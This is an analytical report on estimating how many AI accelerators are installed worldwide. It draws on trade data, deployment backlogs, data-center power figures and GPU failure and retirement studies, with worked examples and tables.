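The US Census Bureau publishes monthly totals for each ten-digit product code and partner country, including the value and, for most products, the number of units. It does not publish individual shipments. Some countries add other details. Mexico's Economy Ministry, for example, breaks purchases down by state. Its figures show that Chihuahua, where Ciudad Juárez has many server factories, received $8.3 billion of goods from Taiwan in August 2026.

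The country listed for an import may be where it was assembled, even if its main components came from elsewhere. The US ruling covered racks that Pegatron assembles in Mexico from Taiwanese compute trays, the shelves that hold the processors. Customs decided that the racks are Taiwanese for certain tariffs but still qualify for duty-free treatment as imports from Mexico. US statistics seem to list most such machines under Mexico. They show $89.9 billion of imports from Mexico under heading 8471 in 2025, while Mexico's exports under that heading to all countries exceeded $79 billion in the year to November, according to Brookings (2026).

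World Trade Atlas (2026) warns that BACI, a widely used international trade database, includes Taiwan in a group called "Other Asia, nes". A search for Taiwan by name would miss its exports.

### Separating AI servers from ordinary ones

An AI server costs far more than an ordinary one, so the average value per unit can help separate them. If a record contains ordinary servers and one kind of AI machine, then:

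*AI machines = (total value − units × ordinary price) ÷ (AI machine price − ordinary price)*

Suppose a customs record lists 3,000 units worth $600 million, a mix of AI machines and ordinary servers that cost $10,000 each. If the AI machines are NVL72 racks at $3.35 million each, the record contains about 171 racks with 12,300 GPUs. If they are eight-GPU servers at $270,000 each, it contains about 2,190 of them with 17,500 GPUs. Both interpretations fit the recorded value and unit count, but the second gives over 40% more GPUs.

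The number of units in customs data does not give the number of accelerators. A GB300 rack contains 18 trays with four GPUs each, so the same 72 GPUs can be imported under 8471.50 as one unit (the rack) or 18 (the trays). Filtering by unit value works best with monthly data at the ten-digit level, because each record is less likely to mix several kinds of machine.

The other method is to extend the import trend from before the AI boom, treat the projected value as ordinary equipment, and attribute any imports above it to AI. This requires only dollar values, but it also counts any unusual growth in ordinary computer imports as AI servers.

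With either method, the last steps are to remove goods that leave the country again and to divide by the value of a finished server per accelerator:

*accelerators imported = (imports − ordinary equipment − goods that leave again) ÷ server value per accelerator*

### US imports from Taiwan and Mexico in 2025

Opportimes (2026), citing the US Department of Commerce, reports that the US imported $251.0 billion of computers in 2025, including $89.9 billion from Mexico and $85.5 billion from Taiwan. These figures cover all of heading 8471, so they include laptops and storage drives, but they exclude the parts in 8473.30.

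Coalition for Prosperous America's *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* puts 2020 imports under the same heading at $26.4 billion from Mexico and $8.8 billion from Taiwan. The total, $35.2 billion, is a reasonable low estimate for imports of ordinary equipment. US imports of everything except data-center equipment grew by 37% between 2020 and 2025. If imports of ordinary equipment grew at the same rate, they would have reached $48.2 billion in 2025.

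The goods that leave again are harder to measure. eNCA's *AI boom lifts Mexico tech exports, complicating Trump trade goals* reports that in the first four months of 2026, Mexico sold the United States more than $50 billion of computer equipment and bought $2.2 billion in return, or about 4% as much. The middle column below uses 5% for all goods that leave again, and the other columns use 10% and 0%.

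The value per accelerator ranges from $34,000, the 2023 estimate for an H100 server, to $49,000, the highest estimate for a GB200 rack. These figures are higher than the prices used for Nvidia's revenue because they include the rest of the server or rack.

| | Fewest chips | Middle | Most chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports from Taiwan and Mexico | $175.4 billion | $175.4 billion | $175.4 billion |
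| Ordinary equipment | $48.2 billion | $41.7 billion | $35.2 billion |
| Share of the rest that leaves again | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| AI servers that stay | $114.5 billion | $127.0 billion | $140.2 billion |
| Server value per accelerator | $49,000 | $41,000 | $34,000 |
| Accelerators | 2.3 million | 3.1 million | 4.1 million |

The middle figure is plausible given that Nvidia may have sold 3.7 million to 4.5 million Blackwells worldwide in fiscal 2026. But the calculation assumes that every accelerator came in an Nvidia server, and Patel and colleagues report that Amazon has its Trainium2 racks assembled in Mexico. If 1 million of the imported chips were Trainium2s, each worth an assumed $10,000 including its share of the server's value, the total would rise to about 3.9 million. A cheap chip that sells in large numbers causes the same error here as the H20 did in estimates based on Nvidia's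 revenue.

Leaving out code 8473.30, which covers computer parts, also makes the count too low, because some boards go to factories in the United States. Apricitas' *The Tariff Exemption Behind the AI Boom* put imports of computer parts from Taiwan at about $30 billion a year. If all of that were Blackwells at $37,200 each, it would add about 800,000 chips a year. The real number must be lower, since the code includes many other parts.

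The declared value of a board may be misleading too. According to Patel and colleagues, Foxconn and Wistron mount the GPUs on boards and sell the boards back to Nvidia, which then sells them to server manufacturers. If a board enters the United States before Nvidia sells it, its declared value might be closer to what Nvidia paid than to what Nvidia charges. Dividing that value by Nvidia's selling price would greatly underestimate the number of chips.

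The choice of codes matters even more than the price. Michael Waugh, an adviser at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a language model to sort more than 18,000 product codes by relevance to AI. Horwich (2026), in *Much more than microchips*, reports that Waugh found 645 highly relevant codes, with $379 billion of imports in 2025. The Coalition for a Prosperous America counted $653 billion in nine categories of data-center equipment. These totals are useful for studying AI's effect on trade, but they include copper, cooling equipment and transformers, so dividing them by $41,000 would overcount accelerators, giving 9 million and 16 million.

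### An update for 2026

Mexico exported $82.9 billion of servers in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Picture This* (2026). The United States took about 94% of Mexico's server exports over the preceding year, which suggests it took $78 billion in the half-year. Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter* puts Mexico's share of US server imports in that period at 34.5% and Taiwan's at 36%, so imports from Taiwan were probably around $81 billion.

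Applying the middle calculation to these figures, and allowing for half a year's ordinary equipment, gives 3.2 million accelerators in six months. That looks too high, because Nvidia's compute revenue for its two quarters to July 2026 was roughly $130 billion, enough for about 3.0 million Blackwells worldwide at $43,000 each. Chips from Amazon and other designers could explain some of the excess. Server value per accelerator had probably also risen, partly because of memory prices. At $55,000 per accelerator, the import estimate falls to 2.4 million.

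### Chips that cross more than one border

A worldwide total of exports counts many servers twice. When a tray exported from Taiwan goes into a rack exported from Mexico, both countries' exports include the same GPUs. S&P Global Market Intelligence reports that Mexico imported $15.1 billion of servers from Taiwan in 2025 and $28.4 billion in the first half of 2026. At $41,000 per accelerator, the 2025 figure could represent up to 370,000 chips counted twice. De Soyres and colleagues' figure of $272 billion for world trade under the three codes in the first half of 2025 includes such repeated crossings, so converting it into a number of chips would overcount them.

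Mexico's exports are also a poor measure of what Mexico makes. IELP Blog's *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers to the United States* (2026) quotes experts who say Mexican content could realistically reach only 3–7% of a server's value. Nearly everything else in the server has already crossed at least one border.

Counting only US imports avoids most of this, unless the chips enter the United States twice. A board can fly from Taiwan to Texas, travel to Ciudad Juárez by truck and return in a finished rack. About a third of US exports of AI-related goods go to Mexico, according to the think tank México, ¿Cómo Vamos? (2026). Waugh believes some of this traffic comes from supply chains that cross the border several times. Subtracting US exports to Mexico under all three codes removes the second count, provided the exporter declares the chips under one of those codes.

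Since January 2026, some chips bound for China have also passed through the United States. The license terms in the Federal Register (2026) limit sales to China to 50% of the volume sold for use in the United States, and they require an independent laboratory to check every shipment of H200-class chips before it leaves the country for China. An H200 made in Taiwan and sold to China under these terms therefore counts first as a US import and later as a US export. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the October 2026 quarter amounted to roughly 93,000 chips by the earlier estimate. Analysts who don't subtract exports to China would count those chips as additions to US data centers.

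Other chips never appear in trade data because they don't cross a border, such as a Huawei accelerator made and installed in China. A server that Supermicro builds in California and sends to Texas doesn't appear either, although its GPUs probably entered the US as imported boards. Adding US server production to board imports would count those GPUs twice.

### Tariffs and changes in classification

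Tariffs can change when and where servers enter a country without changing how many are bought. De Soyres and colleagues attribute part of the surge in early 2025 to companies importing ahead of expected tariffs. In April 2025 the US government announced a 32% tariff on Taiwanese goods, and servers were not exempt at first. Patel and colleagues pointed out that goods under the three codes could still enter duty-free from Mexico, even if their parts came from Asia. Mexico's server exports roughly tripled in 2025. The worked example therefore adds the figures for Taiwan and Mexico together, so that a server moving from one route to the other does not change the total.

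A narrower 25% tariff followed in January 2026 (ITIF, *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports*, 2026). According to LexBlog, it applies, with some exemptions, to goods under the same three codes if their chips meet certain performance criteria. Importers without an exemption have a reason to look for another code. If imports under one code fall suddenly and imports under another rise by a similar amount, the cause is more likely to be reclassification than a change in demand.

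Governments also sometimes split and renumber codes, which creates false breaks in ten-digit data. Using six-digit totals avoids most of these breaks.

Monthly figures are noisy even without a new tariff. US imports of all goods from Taiwan rose from $20.5 billion in June 2026 to $25.7 billion in July, according to FRED's *U.S. Imports of Goods by Customs Basis from Taiwan* (2026). Multiplying either month by 12 would give a poor annual estimate.

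### Comparing both sides of a border

Mirror statistics compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports. Taiwan reported $198.2 billion of exports to the United States in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, and the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) reported $201.4 billion of imports from Taiwan. The two figures differ by only 1.6%, which is good evidence that neither country missed much of the trade.

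Although small as a percentage, the $3.2 billion gap is larger than any chip-smuggling case made public so far. Epoch AI describes an indictment that accuses Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. *5G CATS* (2026) reports that US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business in October 2026 over more than $300 million of servers allegedly sent to China through Malaysia and Singapore. Shipping delays, different valuation rules or goods that travel through a third country could easily produce a gap larger than the amounts in these cases.

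Diversion may not create a gap between two countries' trade records. Suppose a company ships $300 million of servers from Taiwan to Malaysia and declares them correctly in both places, so the two records match. If it then smuggles the servers into China without declaring them to Malaysia or China, neither country records the shipment, and their figures match too. A gap appears only when the company declares the goods on one side of the border and hides or mislabels them on the other.

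Some analysts instead compare flows into and out of a third country. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, which campaigns for tariffs, found that Chinese exports of electrical transformers to Vietnam rose by $1.5 billion between 2020 and 2025, while US imports of transformers from Vietnam rose by $1.4 billion. It calls this a sign of potential transshipment, in which Chinese goods pass through Vietnam to avoid tariffs. But Vietnam could also have used the Chinese transformers and exported ones it made itself. The comparison is more convincing as evidence against transshipment. China sent Mexico only $0.46 billion of switchgear over a period when Mexico sent the United States $41.5 billion, so very little of Mexico's switchgear could have been relabeled Chinese goods.

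A jump in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia is the usual warning sign of AI chip smuggling. 3DTested reported a 366% increase in chip shipments to Malaysia, but acknowledged that customs codes alone can't separate AI servers from cheap laptops. Malaysia was also building data centers, so the increase by itself is weak evidence of smuggling. Checking whether the chips stayed in Malaysia requires evidence from the data centers. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it had imported from Nvidia. Some of the missing chips could have been in storage, but a shortfall at one company is much more specific evidence than a gap between two countries' trade totals.

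Estimates of smuggling rely mainly on court cases and reporting. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) collected news reports that put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 at tens to hundreds of thousands. An estimate for China should include a range for these chips, but a world total should not add them, because Nvidia or another designer has already counted the original sale.

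## Estimating chips delivered but not yet powered on

Sales and customs records can show that a chip has left its maker or entered a country, but not that anyone has switched it on. To get from cumulative shipments to installed stock, the estimator has to subtract the deployment backlog. Companies don't publish their backlogs, so the estimator calculates the total from how long chips wait to be switched on.

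### When the wait begins

For a count based on Nvidia's revenue, the wait begins when Nvidia books the sale. That happens when control of the product passes to the customer, according to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026). The wait therefore includes building the server if the customer is a server manufacturer, but not the weeks between making the components and selling the chip. The backlog also excludes the unsold chips in Nvidia's own inventory, which Nvidia valued at $25.8 billion in April 2026.

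Other counts start later in the supply chain, so they need a shorter delay. For example, when a cloud company announces that chips have "landed", the servers have probably already been built and shipped.

*Counting Real AI Capacity*, a report by the consultancy Creative Strategies, tracks fourteen steps between a GPU order and computing power that a customer can pay for, and finds that the hardest steps now lie outside the chip. The table groups the steps after the sale into six stages. The durations are assumptions because companies rarely publish actual figures.

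| Step | Assumed duration |
|---|---|
| Server assembly | 3–6 weeks |
| Transport | 1–2 weeks |
| Rack installation | 1–2 weeks |
| Cooling and network work | 1–3 weeks |
| Testing | 1–3 weeks |
| Waiting for a building or grid connection | None at a ready site, otherwise months or more than a year |

The first five steps add up to 7–16 weeks. Buying finished racks can shorten the work at the site. Dell said the GB300 racks it supplied to the cloud company CoreWeave came assembled and tested for fast installation (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's newest top-tier AI supercomputers deployed for the first time*). But some of that work is now done at the factory instead, so the total time since Nvidia's sale may not shrink by as much.

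Fortune's *The AI frenzy could fall flat as companies hoard chips* (2024) put the development time for a new data center at three to five years. Chips don't normally wait that long, because buyers start construction well before the chips arrive. The wait depends on how long after delivery the building and its power connection are ready.

### The backlog formula

If deliveries are steady, then:

*deployment backlog = delivery rate × average delay*

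The middle estimate for Nvidia's October 2026 quarter was 1.78 million chips, or about 137,000 a week. At that rate, an average delay of 11 weeks would leave about 1.5 million Nvidia chips waiting to be powered on.

When shipments are growing, it is easier to work with the share of chips that are running. Suppose cumulative shipments *S* multiply by *g* every year, and every chip waits *d* years. The chips running today are the ones that customers had received *d* years ago:

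*chips running = S(today − d) = S(today) × g^(−d)*

*share running = g^(−d)*

The total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*. If chips are powered on three months after delivery, the share of delivered computing power that is running is 3.3^(−0.25), or 74%. With a six-month delay, it is 3.3^(−0.5), or 55%.

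The simpler formula slightly overstates the backlog if the estimator uses today's delivery rate, because deliveries were lower three months ago than they are today. Under steady growth, today's rate is *S* × ln(*g*) per year, so a three-month delay gives a backlog of 30% instead of 26%. Using the chips actually delivered over the past three months avoids the error.

The gap is smaller for the number of chips, because part of the growth in computing power comes from better chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that the computing power of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, with the number of chips in each system and the performance of each chip both growing 1.6-fold a year. If chips improved at that rate worldwide, 3.3-fold growth in computing power would mean about 2.1-fold growth in the number of chips.

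| Annual growth in cumulative shipments | 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold (computing power since 2022) | 74% running | 55% | 30% |
| 2.5-fold (computing power at the more recent rate) | 80% | 63% | 40% |
| 2.1-fold (number of chips) | 83% | 69% | 48% |

The chips not yet powered on are the newest and most powerful, so they make up a larger share of computing power than of units. The 2.1-fold figure may be slightly low, because Pilz and colleagues note that leading supercomputers use better chips than average. If the typical chip improved more slowly than those chips, the number of chips must have grown faster, and the share running would be lower.

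### Evidence that chips are waiting

The best-known statement about unpowered chips comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who said on a podcast in 2025 that Microsoft was "not chip supply constrained" (Notebookcheck). The problem was power, he said, and a company could have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" (Benzinga, *Microsoft Has the Chips—But Can’t Plug Them In*). His remark is good evidence that the problem existed, but it doesn't include the number of chips or the length of the delay. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, had expected the company's capacity shortage to ease in the fiscal year that began in July 2025, but by October she no longer did, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025).

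In August 2026, the Guardian reported, based on internal documents, that Microsoft had about 2.2 million accelerators installed. Microsoft disputed the report, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026). According to ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026), the reported figure was half what experts had projected, and Microsoft had once planned to have 1.8 million by the end of 2024. Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry who worked on the investigation, argues in *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026) that cloud companies are buying GPUs that will take years to install.

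A rough estimate of Microsoft's purchases suggests a much smaller backlog. Nvidia had shipped 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Its compute revenue over the next two quarters, about $111 billion, was enough for roughly 2.7 million more at $41,000 each. If Microsoft received 21% of the total, the same as Epoch AI's estimate of its share of Nvidia's data-center revenue, it had about 2 million by the end of April 2026, slightly fewer than the 2.2 million accelerators reportedly installed. The installed figure may include older Nvidia chips and other companies' accelerators, so several hundred thousand newer GPUs could still have been waiting to be powered on. But the experts' projections may also have been too high.

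Zitron's own description of the installed chips is also hard to reconcile with a typical delay of years. He says they include "a decent amount" of GB200s and GB300s, and the GB300 only began shipping in mid-2025. Microsoft must have powered on some of these chips within about a year of the first shipments.

The most detailed evidence concerns Amazon. In October 2026, Business Insider described internal emails about a new process, Early Rack Receipt, under which Amazon takes ownership of finished racks before their final installation. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports that Amazon expected about $5 billion of GB300 racks in August and roughly $3 billion more every month. Some sites had room for the racks but not enough power, so Amazon stored them in warehouses. *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses* (Sunil, 2026) reports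 that at least one team had no "clear forecasted path" for getting its racks into data centers.

At $3 million to $4 million per rack, $3 billion a month buys 54,000 to 72,000 GPUs. If each rack waited three months, Amazon would have 160,000 to 220,000 GPUs in storage at any time. But the waiting time isn't given in the emails, and some of the racks may not be waiting for power. NVIDIA (2026) reported $89.0 billion of data-center revenue for the quarter ended in July. If Amazon's share was still about 9%, as in 2025, it was buying around $2.7 billion of Nvidia hardware a month. Early Rack Receipt may therefore cover most of Amazon's Nvidia racks, including many that will be installed on schedule.

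Amazon's spokesperson said that storing finished hardware near its sites was common practice and denied that the company as a whole lacked a plan for installing it, according to *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026). Neither that statement nor chief executive Andy Jassy's figure of one chip installed about every 14 seconds rules out a large backlog. The backlog would still grow if chips arrived faster than Amazon installed them.

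Owners have a strong reason to install chips quickly. *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, puts the rental price of a B200 at $6.01 an hour, about 40% above its January low. At that price, an owner who could rent out a chip full time loses about $4,400 in rent for each month it waits. This makes long voluntary delays unlikely, although the high price also suggests that powered chips are scarce.

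Some reports of "idle" chips describe chips that are powered on and so belong in the installed stock. In City AM's *Half of AI’s most expensive chips are sitting idle, says tech expert*, for example, an executive at the networking company Ciena says that GPUs spend half their time waiting for data.

### Construction accounts and late buildings

Company accounts can set an upper limit on the value of waiting chips. Companies start depreciating equipment when it is ready for use, and until then many list it under "construction in progress" or assets not yet in service. That total also includes unfinished buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers. Suppose a company reports $60 billion of construction in progress, and AI servers cost $55,000 per accelerator. About 270,000 chips are waiting if those servers make up a quarter of the total, and about 545,000 if they make up half.

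This method misses chips that a server manufacturer still owns or that the company leases. The backlog can also appear to grow when chips have only changed owners. Before Early Rack Receipt, Amazon took ownership of a finished rack when it reached the data center. Now the rack can appear in Amazon's accounts earlier, but if Nvidia sold the GPUs to a server manufacturer, they were already part of the worldwide backlog.

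Satellite images show whether data centers are behind schedule. The analytics company SynMax found possible delays at 40% of AI data-center construction sites, though the companies involved denied them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays*. One example is a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas, that Oracle is due to equip for OpenAI. Oracle expected delivery in the second half of 2026, but in early April only six plots were clear and only one showed signs of construction.

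At about 2,400 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that campus could run around 580,000 Blackwells. Only the chips that arrive before the campus can power them add to the backlog, and Oracle may postpone the delivery or send the chips to another site.

### Choosing a distribution of delays

Delays vary too much for a single figure to be realistic for every chip. The estimator can divide deliveries into groups, calculate the share running in each, and take the weighted average. The shares and delays below are assumptions based on the evidence above. The last two columns use growth of 3.3-fold for computing power and 2.1-fold for chips.

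| Group | Share of deliveries | Delay | Computing power running | Chips running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site ready | 70% | 2 months | 82% | 88% |
| Site somewhat late | 25% | 5 months | 61% | 73% |
| Long wait for power or a building | 5% | 12 months | 30% | 48% |
| All deliveries | 100% | 3.25 months on average | 74% | 83% |

By this method, about 16.5 million of the roughly 20 million accelerators that Epoch AI counted at the end of 2025 were running, before subtracting any retired chips. The number would be 17.7 million if every chip took two months to power on after delivery, and 13.8 million if every chip took six.

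In this example, the group with a year-long wait accounts for only 13% of the computing power in the backlog. Almost half of the backlog is at sites that are ready. A fast-growing industry can therefore have a large backlog even without a power shortage.

A few badly delayed sites also affect the total differently from a general delay. Suppose every chip waits two months, so 82% of computing power is running. If the delay rises to three months everywhere, the share falls to 74%. If 10% of chips wait a year and the rest wait two months, the average delay is also three months, but 77% of computing power is running. The worldwide totals are close, but in the second case one company or region could hold much of the backlog.

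The main mistake to avoid is applying the delay at a notorious site to the whole industry. If every site had a 12-month delay, only 30% of computing power would be running. News reports make this mistake easy because they cover GPUs stranded in warehouses but usually not racks installed on time.

### Checking the result against power

Every running chip needs electricity, so data-center power gives a separate estimate of how many are on. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts the total power of an AI data center at roughly twice the rated power of its chips. The rest goes to other server parts, networking, cooling and losses. That gives:

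*chips running = data-center power used for AI ÷ (rated power per chip × 2)*

Pilz and colleagues report that xAI's Colossus had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025 and required about 300 megawatts. Each chip is rated at 700 watts, so the formula predicts 280 megawatts, only 7% less.

The overhead factor is still uncertain. *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026) reports Nvidia's claim that as little as 60% of a data center's power goes to actual AI work. An estimator shouldn't convert that directly into an overhead factor, because the lost 40% includes power that running chips use on failed and restarted jobs.

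The Microsoft figures show why it matters what a power figure includes. Zitron calculated about 1.993 gigawatts for the GPUs in operation, and cites a Bloomberg report that about 2 gigawatts of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts centered on AI chips. Although the two figures nearly match, Zitron's probably covers little more than the chips themselves. Dividing it by 2.2 million chips gives 906 watts each, which is between the rated power of an H100 and the roughly 1,200 watts of a GPU in a GB200 rack. The data centers would need about 4 gigawatts to run that many chips. If Bloomberg's 2 gigawatts covered everything at the sites, it could run only 1.1 million of them, and someone who overlooked the difference between chip power and site power could conclude that half of Microsoft's installed GPUs had no power.

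Even with consistent figures, a small error in power per chip can cause a large error in the estimated backlog. Suppose a company has received 1 million Blackwells and uses 2 gigawatts for them. At 2,400 watts per chip, 833,000 are running and 167,000 are waiting. The backlog falls to 74,000 if the true wattage per chip is 10% lower and rises to 242,000 if it is 10% higher.

A worldwide check is harder because no one publishes total AI power. Four million Blackwells, about the number Nvidia sold in fiscal 2026, would need 9.6 gigawatts. *Where Are All The Data Centers*, from Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, cites the property firm CBRE's figure of 2.5 gigawatts of net absorption, or growth in occupied capacity, in primary markets in 2025, and other reports of 0.7 to 2 gigawatts per quarter, or 2.8 to 8 gigawatts a year. Even 8 gigawatts would run only 3.3 million of the Blackwells.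 However, CBRE's figure covers leased space in the largest markets, while cloud companies also build their own data centers and can put new chips in existing ones. The shortfall is a reason to consider delays longer than three months, but the power figures are too incomplete to show how many chips are waiting to be powered on.

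## Subtracting failed and retired chips

The last step in the accounting is to subtract the chips that have left service. Owners rarely announce these, so estimators infer them from failure studies, company accounts and rental prices. These sources record four different events, and two of them leave the chip running:

| Event | What happens to the chip | Effect on the installed stock |
|---|---|---|
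| Interruption | A fault stops a job, and the chip resumes work after a restart, reset or repair | None |
| Permanent failure | The chip no longer works and the owner has to replace it | One chip fewer |
| Economic retirement | The chip works, but the owner removes it because a newer one would earn more from the same power | One chip fewer, unless someone else installs it |
| Accounting write-off | The chip's value in the accounts falls to zero | None |

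If Nvidia replaces a permanently failed chip for free under warranty, it records revenue from only one sale, and the data center still has one working chip. A revenue-based count therefore needs no subtraction for that failure, but a count based on wafers or packaging does, because Nvidia made two chips.

### Survival curves and hazard rates

A survival curve, *S(t)*, gives the share of chips still in service at age *t*. The hazard rate is the rate at which chips that have reached a given age leave service. If 1,000 chips begin their third year and 30 leave during it, the hazard rate for that year is about 3%. Adding up the hazard over a chip's life gives the survival curve:

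*S(t) = exp(−hazard accumulated up to age t)*

The simplest assumption is a fixed lifetime, in which every chip works until a certain age and then leaves. Another is a constant failure rate, which gives *S(t) = exp(−t ÷ L)* for an average life of *L* years. A Weibull curve is more flexible:

*S(t) = exp(−(t ÷ λ)^k)*

In the Weibull curve, *λ* sets the time scale and *k* sets the shape. The failure rate rises with age if *k* is above 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and stays constant if *k* is exactly 1.

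An estimator can use separate survival curves for failures and economic retirements, and multiply them if the two are independent. For example, if 95% of chips have not failed by age four and owners have kept 80% of the working ones, 76% are still in service.

### Three curves on one shipment series

The series below is invented but has roughly the size and growth of the real one. Cumulative shipments grow 2.1-fold a year in chips and 3.3-fold in computing power. All three curves have an average life of five years, and the Weibull curve uses *k* = 3 and *λ* = 5.6 years.

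| Average age | Chips shipped | H100-equivalents per chip | Surviving: fixed lifetime | Surviving: constant rate | Surviving: Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 years | 10.5 million | 1.40 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 1.5 years | 5.0 million | 0.90 | 100% | 74% | 98% |
| 2.5 years | 2.4 million | 0.55 | 100% | 61% | 91% |
| 3.5 years | 1.1 million | 0.35 | 100% | 50% | 78% |
| 4.5 years | 0.5 million | 0.20 | 100% | 41% | 60% |
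| 5.5 years | 0.25 million | 0.15 | 0% | 33% | 39% |

Multiplying each year's shipments by its survival share and adding up gives very different totals:

| | Fixed lifetime | Constant rate | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in service, out of 19.75 million | 19.5 million | 15.5 million | 18.8 million |
| Share of chips lost | 1.3% | 21.6% | 4.6% |
| H100-equivalents in service, out of 21.0 million | 21.0 million | 17.7 million | 20.7 million |
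| Share of H100-equivalents lost | 0.2% | 16.0% | 1.7% |

The average life is the same in every column, so it can't determine the loss by itself. More than half of the chips are less than a year old, so the rate at which chips fail or are retired in their first two years matters much more than the average life. A constant rate with a five-year average life removes 18% of chips in their first year, while the other two curves remove almost none.

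When the annual hazard is low, the share of chips lost is roughly the hazard multiplied by the average age of the stock. The average age in this series is 1.3 years for chips and 0.9 years for computing power, so a steady 2% hazard would remove about 2.6% of the chips and 1.8% of the computing power.

### Titan's failures came late

The longest detailed record comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020) analyzes more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation there.

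Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that Titan had about one failure a week for roughly its first two years, compared with a projected one a day. If each failure involved a different GPU, the annual failure rate was 0.3% instead of the projected 2%. Failures began to climb in mid-2015, and at the peak Titan was losing 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU, which is an annual rate of 23%.

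The cause was a manufacturing fault on the card that held the GPU, not in the GPU chip. By July 2017 the laboratory had replaced 9,500 GPUs, just over half of the total. Many were still working, but Nvidia's predictive model had identified them as likely to fail.

*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) studies the 19,319 GPUs that the laboratory had installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 failed with uncorrectable memory errors and 1,127 lost their connection to the host processor. The other 15,099 are "censored", meaning that observation ended before they failed. The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard method, can still use them. At each failure, it calculates the share of the GPUs then under observation that survived, and multiplies these shares together. A censored GPU counts as a survivor until its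 observation ends and then drops out of the calculation.

Failures of both kinds clustered around an age of 3.5 years, and memory errors peaked again later. Min and colleagues modeled the memory errors with a mixture of two distributions because a single Weibull curve would have smoothed the two peaks into one.

The laboratory removed many of these GPUs early, so we can't conclude that 78% of them (15,099 of 19,319) could have lasted for Titan's whole life. The Kaplan-Meier estimate also assumes that censored units are no more likely to fail than the rest. Nvidia's model was used to select the GPUs most at risk, so the curve is probably too optimistic. Zimmer and colleagues note that a healthy GPU can have an occasional memory error, which biases the curve in the other direction.

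Heat also mattered. *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, finds lower survival among GPUs at the top of each cabinet than at the bottom. Titan's survival curve is a poor guide to H100s, which are different cards with different cooling, but it is evidence that a fleet can look very reliable for more than two years and then deteriorate quickly.

### Why training interruptions overstate losses

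The most quoted failure data for H100s come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. It attributes 58.7% of the unexpected ones to GPU problems.

Epoch AI counted 268 GPU-related failures in that run. At that rate, there would be about 1,810 failures a year, equal to 11% of the number of GPUs, or one failure for every nine years of GPU operation. The nine-year figure is a mean time to failure, which Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) define in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* as operating time divided by the number of failures. It would equal the average lifespan of a GPU only if every failure destroyed a GPU.

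Meta has since published figures for a larger run, on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs per server, that is 10.5 interruptions a year for every 100 GPUs, compared with about 17 for Llama 3.

Most of those interruptions did not involve a broken GPU. The categories that name GPU memory, computing circuits or temperature account for 214 of the 678 interruptions, or 32%. Counting only these lowers the annual rate to 3.3 per 100 GPUs. A further 18% involved devices on the servers' internal connections, including some GPUs and storage drives with a firmware bug. Others came from software, maintenance and network cables.

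One faulty machine can also cause many interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 cases of numerical errors to seven servers. Calculating an annual failure rate from all 37 cases would overstate the number of faulty machines about fivefold.

Many GPUs resume work without repair. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training processes resolved 73%. If restarting resolved the same shares of the 3.3 GPU interruptions a year per 100 GPUs, between 0.9 and 2.6 would have needed a reset, repair or replacement. This estimate is rough because it mixes data from different companies and leaves out the GPU faults in the 18% category. Permanent failures should still be a fraction of the remaining interruptions.

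Readers of headlines about larger clusters can make an even bigger error if they count each job failure as a dead GPU. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, or 29,200 times a year, which would wrongly imply that 29% of the GPUs die annually.

### Other field studies

Studies of whole fleets describe a similar cycle of faults and repairs. Kokolis and colleagues followed 24,000 A100s at Meta for 11 months. When a server there fails a health check, the scheduler stops giving it work until it passes every check. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, points out that operators also exclude servers because they are slow or as a precaution, so an excluded server isn't necessarily defective.

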